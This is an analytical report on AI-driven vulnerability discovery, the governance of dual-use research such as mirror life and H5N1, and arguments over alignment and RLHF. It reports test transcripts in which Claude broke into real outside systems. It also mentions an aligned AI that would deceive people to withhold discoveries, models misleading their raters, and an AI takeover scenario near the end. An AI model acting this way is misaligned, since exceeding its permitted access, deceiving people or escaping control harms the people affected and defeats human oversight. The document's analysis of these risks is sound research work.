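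Even with these reservations, the difference between hours and weeks is large, which implies that finding more flaws helps defenders only if they can also install the patches quickly. Hospitals and factories often can't, because their equipment has to keep running or depends on the manufacturer for updates. A patch might therefore protect most users of a program while endangering those who can't install it quickly.

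Keeping an unrepaired flaw secret is also getting harder. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maintainers and wait before publishing. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this wait from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws reported from January 2027, and to 45 for others. The company reasons that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Exceptions remain for software that nobody can repair that fast. A shorter deadline pushes maintainers to repair a flaw before an attacker finds it, but if they miss the deadline, publication may help the attacker.

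### Flaws and repairs in 2026

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 newly published flaws between 1 January and 13 November 2026. Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks AI-assisted searching accounts for most of what the company is seeing. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 per cent.

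That steady share of 1.4 per cent means that exploited flaws doubled along with the total, to roughly 1,400 compared with 670. Google counts far fewer, presumably because it uses a narrower definition, but its figures also rose. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. Google's researchers attribute the rise to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws rather than to a large increase in previously unknown ones. They think attackers may be using AI to analyse patches, which would fit the experiments on Firefox and Windows.

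Flaws that AI finds seem to be exploited less often than average. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, quotes a VulnCheck researcher who thinks AI has so far helped people research flaws more than exploit them. The 1 per cent figure is weak support for this view because it covers only flaws that AI found, mostly for defenders, and leaves out attackers who use AI to exploit flaws that people found.

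The record on repairs looks worse. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Glasswing also reports flaws to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain, and Anthropic lists these reports in a public ledger. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in early November and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent.

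VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this a staggering failure, and notes that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 possible flaws to its ledger in two months but only 15 fixes. That judgement is probably too harsh, because the ledger misses many repairs. Anthropic updates it only occasionally, and it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own products (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026). By the end of November, Anthropic was reporting 629 confirmed patches (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026), nearly three times the earlier figure but still only about an eighth of the flaws reported.

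People's time seems to be the main limit. By October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Outside reviewers confirmed 94 per cent of the ones they checked, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The new service sends findings directly to volunteers, without that check. When VulnCheck wrote, curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of its first 34 published reports and decided that 19 of those 25 were not vulnerabilities. The programmer Simon Willison quotes curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, as saying in the spring that he was already spending hours a day on security reports, many of them really good.

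### How growing investment can shift the balance

The offence–defence balance describes whether a given advance helps attackers or defenders more. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that this balance can depend on how much both sides invest. In their models of ground invasions and of attacks on software, extra investment by both sides favours attackers at low levels of investment and defenders at high levels.

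A simplified version for software, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same chance p of finding any one of them, independently of each other. Defenders repair a share r of the flaws they find before anyone can exploit them. The number of flaws that attackers can use is then, on average,

100 × p × (1 − r × p)

| Chance of finding each flaw | All repaired in time | 90% repaired in time | 50% repaired in time |
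|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 17.1 | 49.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 50 |

When defenders fix flaws quickly, better searching by both sides helps attackers at first, because they find flaws that defenders have missed. It later helps defenders, because they miss almost nothing. But if repair is so slow that defenders fix no more than half of the flaws they find in time, better searching by both sides always leaves attackers with more flaws to use.

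The assumption that attackers and defenders find flaws independently is doubtful, because they may use similar models and find the same flaws. That would help defenders, since attackers would know of fewer flaws that defenders had missed. But it would also make repair more important, because if both sides found exactly the same flaws, attackers could use only the ones that defenders had failed to repair.

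Carlini and colleagues accept that attackers could gain in the short term, but they expect defenders to have the advantage eventually, partly because developers will use models to remove flaws before they release new code. They cite fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard tool of defence. The precedent is encouraging but inexact, because a fuzzer, unlike a model, doesn't write the exploit.

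Nobody can yet say where software belongs in the table. Only a small share of the flaws in the ledger have been repaired, but that doesn't mean r is low, because maintainers may still fix most of them before anyone attacks them. By November, VulnCheck had found 442 published flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding, and attackers had exploited two of them.

### Discoveries whose uses are still unclear

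People who find a software flaw usually know what it could be used for, but AI systems also produce new understanding whose uses are unclear. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, which bacteria use to defend against viruses and biologists have adapted to edit genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reported in October that nobody yet knew what the new system did.

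Nielsen's dial argument doesn't help much here, because a reviewer can't look for the reverse of a benefit that nobody has identified. His upstream argument might apply, but it would be a reason to expect both good and bad uses. CRISPR has had both. Doctors use it to treat sickle cell disease, and in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had used it to edit embryos that became twin girls. A court later jailed him for this.

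It is also unclear how much the AI search added. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying. Anthropic replied in The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them. If the Copenhagen team already had the finding, the search probably brought forward its uses, good or bad, by months at most.

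In cryptography, the possible uses are clearer, but the repairs can be much harder. Carlini and colleagues list three reports of flaws that Mythos Preview found in cryptography libraries, the shared code that programs use for encryption. They withheld the details but published a hash of each report, a short code computed from its contents that can't be used to recover the text. They can later prove what they knew in April without revealing the flaws to attackers now. Physicists in 1939 also tried to establish priority while delaying publication, but they didn't have this method.

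Maintainers can patch a library if the fault is in the code, but if a person or an AI system found a weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method, everyone would have to stop using the method. Much of today's encryption relies on number theory, the subject Hardy thought had no warlike purpose, so a mathematician with no interest in secrets could find such a weakness. Replacing an encryption method is slow. The American standards agency NIST began work in 2016 on encryption that could withstand quantum computers, and Anthropic's *Security* news page lists a joint statement on the transition, dated December 2026. Even a quick replacement couldn't protect messages that an eavesdropper had already recorded. Defenders would still need to know about the weakness, because otherwise they would keep using the broken method.

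### What the records miss

Anthropic's September 2026 report on malicious uses of Claude describes operations that its staff identified and disrupted. It might omit an attacker who split a job into innocent-looking questions, and it would not include one who used a private computer to run an open-weights model, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

A company can miss break-ins by its own AI even when it searches its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. The search found three. Staff later found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts the search had overlooked. A far larger search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no others as serious. Anthropic had complete transcripts and knew what it was looking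 for, whereas outside investigators may not be able to tell whether an attacker used AI at all.

There is also no comparison group. Epoch AI mentions sceptics who point out that the release of GPT-5.5 didn't lead to a catastrophe, but nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without it, or how many its guardrails and its use by defenders prevented. The rise in exploited flaws is hard to explain for the same reason. Attackers may have used AI, or they may have had more published flaws to choose from, and researchers may have become better at noticing attacks.

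If more open-source projects want Anthropic's free scanning than it can serve at once, Anthropic could choose at random which to scan first. Researchers could then compare attacks on the scanned projects with attacks on those still waiting. Attacks are rare enough that this would require a great many projects. It would also measure only the effect of giving AI to defenders, because nobody can randomly assign which attackers get it.

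## Governing research whose uses cannot be foreseen

People who make rules for research usually know less than an AI company knows about its own models, because they must decide before anyone can tell what others might do with the results. David Collingridge described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harms. By the time they can see the harms, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

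A rule can apply when researchers choose a question, while they do the work, when they publish, or when someone tries to buy what they would need for a harmful use. An earlier rule can prevent more, but the people making it know less about what it will prevent.

### Choosing the question

Rules that apply before research begins work through money and reputation. Funders refuse to pay for a line of work, and scientists agree not to pursue it. If they succeed, the dangerous knowledge is never produced, so nobody has to guard it.

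Mirror life is the clearest recent case. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands, but known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argue that it would function as well as the bacterium it copied, but that other organisms would have trouble dealing with it. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by shape, and experiments show that mirror proteins don't reliably trigger antibodies. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect a mirror one. Some common bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness, so a mirror version could survive even though it couldn't digest many ordinary nutrients. In the worst case, it would spread through soil and water and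 infect people, animals and crops, with little to stop it.

Scientists raised the danger of mirror life as early as 1992. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) recounts that the US National Science Foundation still awarded $4 million in 2019 to a group that wanted to build mirror cells, and that Chinese and European funders backed related work. *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* (Asimov Press) puts the US grant at $3 million. The purpose was respectable, since enzymes in the body can't easily break down mirror molecules and drugs made from them might therefore last longer.

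An early warning about mirror life had no visible effect on funders for 27 years. A later inquiry, which began almost by chance, had more effect. According to Ornes, in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, someone at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy suggested looking into the risk, and in 2019 the organisation began paying for biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In December 2024, Esvelt and 37 other scientists published a warning with a 299-page technical report. Several of them, including the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, had hoped to help create mirror life. The group recommended that nobody make mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, and that funders refuse to support attempts.

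*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that by July 2026 no research group was known to be trying to create mirror life. Several American funders had ruled out paying for it, and a UNESCO committee had recommended a worldwide moratorium. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, reports that an American and a Chinese arms-control organisation jointly declared that nobody should ever create mirror organisms. But Ireland found no moratorium in place in February, and in November *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) still described the policy discussions as emerging.

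Restraint on mirror life has held so far, but this is an easy case. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that mirror bacteria seem to offer no substantial benefit, whereas nuclear weapons gave their owners a strategic advantage. Most experts also think mirror life is 10 to 30 years away, so its absence in 2026 doesn't show that restraint works.

The difficult choices concern the intermediate steps toward a mirror cell. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would make mirror drugs easier to produce but would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, told Ireland that he would rather nobody built one, but could accept it if nobody then put it into a cell. Adamala and colleagues would allow most work on mirror molecules but stop people from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins.

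The molecular biologist Andrew Ellington doubts that the danger is real. He told Scientific American, in *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that a mirror bacterium would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. Fady wants laboratories to use harmless mirror molecules to test whether immune systems would fail to detect such a bacterium. The warning was also an information hazard, because anyone who wants a weapon could learn from it where to look. George Church, who signed it, has said that a sufficiently mischievous person could already start from published work, according to Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism*. Keeping quiet would have been risky too, because well-meaning researchers would have continued their work.

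### Doing the work

Once a project has begun, reviewers can ask for changes, insist on a safer laboratory or stop an experiment. In the United States they get this power mainly from federal grants, which an institution can lose if it breaks the rules.

In May 2024 the White House science office published a policy, due to take effect a year later, that divided risky research into two categories. The first covered work with listed pathogens and toxins if researchers could reasonably expect it to produce any of nine outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment. The second, which required approval from higher up in government, covered work that might make a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic. Researchers would assess their own projects first, then their institution would review them, and then the funding agency would decide.

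On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. The National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of pathogen studies that summer. The replacement came in July 2026, about ten months late. It goes beyond review by prohibiting some categories of experiment.

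The policy's visible outcome so far is that microbiologists didn't know for more than a year which experiments they would be allowed to finish. Nobody knows whether any version of the policy has prevented an accident or an attack, and it might be impossible to find out, because a prevented outbreak leaves no record.

All the versions also depend on what people expect an experiment to do, which is the weakness the mousepox accident exposed. A list of known pathogens can't include an organism that nobody has made, such as a mirror bacterium. The 2024 policy partly addressed this by requiring researchers to keep reassessing as results came in. Under such a rule, researchers have to notice and report a surprise but don't have to predict it.

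### Publishing

Reviewers of a finished paper know what the researchers found, which is a great advantage. Their difficulty is that other people know it too.

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each found changes that let a form of H5N1 bird flu pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Both men wanted to learn whether it could come to spread easily between people, and which mutations to watch for. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work.

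The board wanted health officials and qualified scientists to get the full papers. Nobody found a practical way to decide who qualified, or to keep the details secret once hundreds of people had them. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting made up largely of flu specialists favoured publishing everything after a delay. Both teams revised their papers, and Fouchier made clear that his virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. In March the board reversed itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

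As far as anyone knows, nobody has misused the mutations. That doesn't prove the board's first recommendation wrong, since an attacker would also have needed skill, equipment and a motive. Public-health laboratories have used the mutations as warning signs in new samples of the virus, though it is hard to say how much this has helped. The dispute did show that publication is a late stage at which to control research. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta three months before the board gave its advice, and editors and referees already had the manuscripts. Szilard had the same trouble in 1939, when he asked other scientists to keep quiet about results that several laboratories were about to get.

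The dispute had more effect on earlier stages of research. Flu researchers voluntarily paused this kind of experiment for a year, and the government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern the same week the board reversed itself.

### Controlling materials and equipment

Controls on materials restrict something an attacker needs without restricting understanding. They have worked fairly well for uranium and plutonium. In biology the nearest equivalent is synthetic DNA, which laboratories order from companies by sending them a sequence. A company can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is.

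Most large DNA suppliers screen orders voluntarily, but not reliably. In 2023 Esvelt's group at MIT tested 38 suppliers by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 flu virus, and 36 of them sent the DNA. The fragments were harmless separately, and turning them into a virus would have taken real skill. Still, the test suggests a determined customer could have got past most suppliers' checks. GCBR Organization Updates reports that by mid-2026 the heads of major AI companies and some DNA suppliers were asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory.

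Controls on suppliers tend to work better when there are few of them. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of ASML, a Dutch company with an effective monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. The United States has pressed ASML since 2018 to restrict sales to China, and people in the industry told Nielsen that the company's lead was surprisingly hard to copy. By contrast, DNA synthesis has dozens of suppliers, and some laboratories have their own machines for making short pieces of DNA.

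Screening purchases may work better for mirror life than for ordinary DNA. No natural organism makes mirror DNA, so anyone who wants it has to start from unusual chemicals, and Adamala and colleagues suggest monitoring who buys them. A company that screens orders for ordinary DNA can only look for sequences already known to be dangerous, so it would probably pass a harmful design that resembled nothing on its list.

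Screening also lets the screener see every customer's research. Nielsen hopes that cryptography can limit this, for instance by letting a company check an encrypted order without reading it. He admits that people don't yet know how to build surveillance that is reliably safe from abuse.

### Whether science can be steered

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi would have doubted most attempts to control which questions scientists study. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he compared scientists to people assembling a jigsaw puzzle, who work fastest when they can all see each other's progress and look for the next piece that fits. If they all waited for a director's instructions, the work would slow to the pace of one person. He argued that no director can know which problems are ready to be solved, because that changes with every new result and only specialists working nearby can see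 it. He concluded that one can "kill or mutilate the advance of science" but cannot shape it.

Michael Polanyi thought the practical benefits of science were "doubly unpredictable", because the discoveries are unpredictable and their uses are incidental to them. He recalled that in January 1945 a BBC programme asked him and Bertrand Russell what technical uses the theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of any. The atomic bomb was dropped that August. Even if the bomb owed little to relativity, neither man had foreseen it.

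In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers posed by other technologies. He thought nobody could permanently ban a technology with large commercial potential, but people could affect the order in which technologies arrive. On this view, vaccines and sensors should come before the means to make new pathogens. Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of bans. Nielsen compares them to the locks on a house, which won't stop a determined burglar but are still worth having.

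The two views conflict less than they seem to. Polanyi was writing about basic science and accepted that practical ends could guide technology. He also had in mind the Soviet Union, where officials backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko against genetics and geneticists went to prison. Those officials dictated what scientists should conclude. Asking scientists to develop vaccines first doesn't dictate their conclusions, so the Lysenko case is poor evidence against doing so. The views do conflict in a field like virology, where a basic finding about how a virus spreads may need little further work before someone can use it.

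American experience with stem cells is a better test. In 2001 President Bush restricted federal funding to embryonic stem-cell lines that already existed. Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012) that American research in the field fell 35 to 40 per cent below the level expected without the restriction. It recovered within a few years, mainly at leading universities and among scientists with foreign partners. A funding rule can evidently slow a field, despite what Polanyi's slogan suggests, but this one didn't do so for long.

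Funders can also pay scientists to change direction, but Kyle Myers found in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) that the National Institutes of Health had to offer substantial sums to get researchers to shift even slightly from their usual topics. Azoulay and colleagues showed that money spent on one disease led to patents on others about half the time. So funders can influence how much people learn about a subject, but they have much less influence over what uses that knowledge turns out to have.

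### How soon someone else would find it

Holding back a discovery achieves little if another laboratory makes it soon afterwards. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. Warren Hagstrom surveyed about 1,700 American scientists for a study published in 1974, and roughly six in ten said that someone else had published their result before them at least once.

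These figures show that rediscovery is common, but not how common. Ogburn and Thomas collected only discoveries that more than one person made. Once a result is published, other people stop looking for it, so we can't tell how long they would have taken to find it.

Secret software flaws get round this problem, because outsiders keep looking. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied about 200 flaws that a private group had kept to itself, and estimated that outsiders found about 5.7 per cent of them each year. Other researchers, looking at different software, have put the rate at 15 per cent or more. If the yearly chance of rediscovery is r, the share still secret after t years is

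(1 − r)ᵗ

At a rate of 5.7 per cent a year, about 56 per cent of secrets would last ten years, compared with about 20 per cent at a rate of 15 per cent. These estimates predate AI models that search for flaws, and the rate is presumably higher now.

The speed of rediscovery also varies in science. Three groups measured the neutrons from fission within weeks of one another, because the discovery of fission had made the question obvious and they already had the equipment. Academics took about four years to rediscover the encryption method that Clifford Cocks had devised in secret at GCHQ. If mirror life needs a decade of expensive work towards a goal that hardly anyone wants, rediscovery should be slow. Secrecy and restraint delay rediscovery longest where few people are looking, and the delay helps only if somebody uses it to prepare a defence.

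### What secrecy costs

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office put secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, many of them in radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order stopped examination of the application and forbade the inventor to disclose the invention or apply for a patent abroad. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended, which allowed the economist Daniel Gross to study their effects.

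In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), Gross found that secrecy orders seem to have kept the inventions out of public view, so compulsory secrecy can work. But the orders also made the inventions harder to commercialise and held back later work that would have built on them. Some companies moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960, fifteen years after the orders ended.

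This supports Polanyi's view that researchers advance by watching one another's results, since hiding the results slowed them down. It doesn't show that the orders were a mistake, because Gross couldn't measure what Germany or Japan would have done with the inventions. The orders also covered patentable devices in wartime, when inventors had unusual reasons to cooperate. Hiding a basic result would probably slow research more, since more people would have built on it, and peacetime scientists would be less willing to accept the secrecy.

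### Whether the dangerous technology is bound to arrive

Nielsen argues that almost all possible technologies will never be invented, however long people explore. This is a reply to the common claim that restraint is pointless because somebody will eventually invent everything. The early steps may be close to inevitable, but the number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts. If a device could include or leave out each of 300 components, it would have 2³⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. People will try a negligible fraction of possible designs, and their institutions and ideas affect which ones they try.

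The arithmetic is right, but it counts designs, and safety depends on their effects. A great many molecules poison the nervous system the same way Schrader's do, so a chemist who never finds one of them may easily find another. The argument is much stronger for an effect that only a few designs can produce, if all of them are very different from anything people want for other reasons. Mirror bacteria may be an example. Adamala and colleagues note that existing life can't evolve into them, because it would have to reverse every molecule at once.

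Societies can probably steer away from some particular inventions, but not from the understanding that makes them possible. This deep understanding is what Nielsen worries about most. By his own account it leads to many uses, and people therefore approach it from many directions. Fission, for example, is a property of uranium, and anyone who fires neutrons at uranium and looks carefully at the products will eventually find it.

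Nielsen (2023) observes in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that people have abandoned or restricted asbestos, leaded petrol and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, although industries profited from them. In those cases the harm had already happened and people could measure it, but mirror life is one of very few cases in which scientists gave up a goal because of a harm that nobody has seen.

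### Who decides

If several laboratories have the same result and each decides for itself whether to publish, the result comes out even if only the most optimistic one judges it safe. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Suppose ten laboratories hold the same dangerous result, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Giving every laboratory a veto creates the opposite problem, because the most cautious one can then suppress something useful.

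A shared decision avoids both problems but raises the question of who should take part. The American board and the participants in the WHO meeting reviewed the same two bird-flu papers within three months of each other and gave opposite advice. Most of the influence at the WHO meeting lay with flu specialists, who understood the experiments best but also had the most to lose from restrictions. The American board was advising on work done partly in the Netherlands, about a virus that was killing people mainly in Asia and Egypt.

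A private funder's suggestion started the inquiry into mirror life, and the scientists who might have done the work wrote the recommendation against it. Their recommendation gained credibility because they were arguing against their own ambitions. But no one can rely on this method, because most scientists asked whether their field is too dangerous will have careers in it.

Nielsen's broader objection to differential technological development is that it assumes more technology is the solution to the problems technology causes. It therefore shifts power towards the people who build technology and away from everyone else who will live with the results. Public funders at least answer to a government, but the American rules changed direction twice in 26 months, and few research programmes can plan around such changes.

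### Judging a use that nobody has imagined

A reviewer who tries to list every possible misuse will miss some and invent others. Because dangerous projects are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can mean that most flagged projects are harmless. If 10 projects in 10,000 are dangerous, and a reviewer catches 8 of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, the reviewer will flag about 508 projects, of which about 500 are harmless. Stopping all of them would do much of the damage that Polanyi feared, while giving each a second review would do far less.

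It is also hard to tell which projects are protective. Nielsen points out that a shield against nuclear missiles sounds purely defensive but might tempt its owner to strike first, since the other side could no longer retaliate. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom listed superintelligence among technologies worth having early because it would reduce other risks. Few people who worry about such risks would list it so confidently now. Nielsen concludes that independent people should keep re-evaluating these judgements, and he wonders whether prediction markets could help.

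Reviewers may do better to ask about a product's properties than about its uses. They can ask whether it can copy itself, whether anyone could reverse its release, whether existing defences would work against it, and how many people could make it. The case against mirror bacteria rests almost entirely on answers to questions like these, and did not require anyone to guess an attacker's plan. Asking the same questions about a paper on neutrons in 1939 would have revealed little, because the danger depended on several later inventions. For that kind of research, reviewers can probably do no more than agree in advance which later result should prompt a halt. Gérard Escher, an adviser at the Geneva foundation GESDA, argued for something similar in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), preferring a few narrow red lines to frameworks meant to anticipate every danger.

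A funder could test fairly cheaply how well reviewers forecast the results of research by sending the same proposals to two separate panels, recording what each expected, and comparing the forecasts with the results some years later. If the panels mostly disagreed, as panels did over bird flu, that would be a reason not to let either one ban research on its own.

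## Governing AI systems that produce new understanding

When a scientist studies something dangerous, a funder usually has to pay for the research, a safety committee may review it, and an editor decides whether to publish the result. Someone who asks an AI model the same question goes through none of these checks. The model does whatever part of the work it can do on a computer and gives the result to that one person, perhaps within minutes. Only the company that runs the model can intervene, and no one can if the user runs the model privately.

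AI models can also improve a field's tools quickly. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes an internal model that rewrote the code of more than 30 open-source programs for predicting and designing biological molecules, making them about four times faster on average in just under four weeks. In an earlier demonstration, Anthropic had let Claude spend up to $10,000 on computing for each protein it was trying to target, so the faster code should let many more laboratories do such work.

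People ask AI systems more questions than any committee could read, and companies leave most of the checking to other AI models. These models can look only for dangers that somebody has thought of. When Claude agents found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, nobody knew what it did, so no reviewer could have said whether it was safe to announce. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) point out in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that it is hard to build biosecurity guardrails without knowing how some AI systems will act.

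An AI company can keep a complete record of what each user asked and what the model answered, which helps people trying to prevent harm. No science funder ever had such a record.

### Nielsen's case against relying on alignment

Alignment usually means training AI systems to do what their users or makers want and to refuse what the makers consider harmful. Nielsen thinks alignment is a subsidiary task, and that treating it as the main one, as many people who worry about superintelligence do, has made the world less safe. He compares alignment to arm strength, which an Olympic swimmer needs but can't win with alone.

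Nielsen argues that the danger lies in the power a system confers, whoever uses it. In his 2026 talk, he compares trying to make such systems safe to trying to make matches that are safe for fire. If a superintelligence can design a pandemic virus, it makes little difference to the victims whether a cult ordered it or the system acted by itself. A perfectly obedient system would only make the cult more capable. Refusals would protect people as long as every such system refused, and he doesn't expect that to last.

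He doesn't expect it to last because "understand reality as deeply as possible" is a simple goal that can be tested against the world, while guardrails depend on people agreeing about what a model shouldn't reveal. Armies, open-source groups and people who value truth for its own sake may each want different limits. He cites Elon Musk's wish for a "TruthGPT" and the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose model seemed in early 2025 to have few or no guardrails against biological weapons.

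This asymmetry is real, but Nielsen probably overstates it. Nearly everyone agrees that a chatbot shouldn't help anyone start a pandemic, and that agreement has been fairly stable. People disagree much more about related subjects, such as virology. A simple goal can also be very expensive to reach, and only a few organisations can train the strongest models. Removing guardrails from a model that anyone can download is far cheaper, so the asymmetry matters most for open-weight models.

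Nielsen's remaining objection is that alignment speeds up development, because a system that does what customers want is a better product. He calls this "market-supplied safety", and his main example is the method that made ChatGPT polite.

### Did training from human feedback speed up the race?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people rate a model's answers and a second model learns to predict their ratings. Further training pushes the first model towards answers the second rates highly. Paul Christiano, a researcher who wanted to make AI safer, worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017. Nielsen thinks it was crucial to the launch of ChatGPT, which helped set off a heavily funded race towards superintelligence.

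In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) accepted that RLHF made AI more useful but thought it had hardly changed the pace of progress. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF anyway. He guessed, wildly by his own account, that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

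He also thought that holding the method back might have backfired, because people would have underestimated language models for longer and then invested more abruptly once they realized their mistake. And he thought researchers needed to fix the simple failures before they could study harder ones, such as a model that learns to mislead the people rating it.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where the post appeared, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a lot, and that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because ordinary people could easily talk to it.

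Their estimates were closer than the argument suggested. Christiano thought that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka thought eight to sixteen. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which would make its share at least four to eight weeks. He later argued that companies couldn't have sold a chatbot without RLHF, citing Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which had become notorious for its hostility to users. But his evidence relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney.

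Even sixteen weeks seems a small loss if the research helps prevent a catastrophe. But these estimates cover a single product, while Nielsen worries about a pattern that repeats whenever companies make a stronger model acceptable to customers. He calls Christiano's essay "thoughtful but unconvincing", though he gives no estimate of his own. Nobody can observe how the 2020s would have gone without ChatGPT, so these figures will probably remain guesses.

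### What alignment might still prevent

A superintelligence that really shared people's interests might see that a line of research was leading to danger and decline to pursue it. People have sometimes seen a danger early, as Szilard did with the chain reaction and biologists did with mirror life. A far more capable system ought to do better, at least where the danger follows from principles it already understands. Even with good intentions, it might still make a mistake like the one behind Castle Bravo if it lacked a necessary measurement.

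*Alignment is confinement* (2025), a reply to Nielsen on the blog Interfluidity, describes possible drawbacks of such protection. The system would have to hide some discoveries from people, and might have to deceive them to keep them from making the same discoveries. It would manage people's abilities instead of adding to them. People also disagree about what the system should aim for, and a system aligned with one group might help that group destroy another.

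Every powerful system would also have to show the same restraint. Nielsen expects several organisations to build superintelligence and to have conflicting aims, unless one of them dominates the rest. A system that declines dangerous research would therefore protect the world best if it had no rivals, but many people would find a system without rivals frightening in itself.

Another reply is that losing control of AI could be catastrophic without any new technology. Suppose AI systems ran most farms, factories and power grids, using robots much like today's. If they all stopped cooperating, people could starve even if nobody had found a recipe for ruin. Nielsen treats an AI takeover as a special case of his argument, with the AI itself as the recipe. That stretches the term, because a recipe for ruin is cheap by definition and he accepts that the first superintelligence will probably be very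 expensive. He expects cheaper ones to follow, but an expensive one could cause the disaster.

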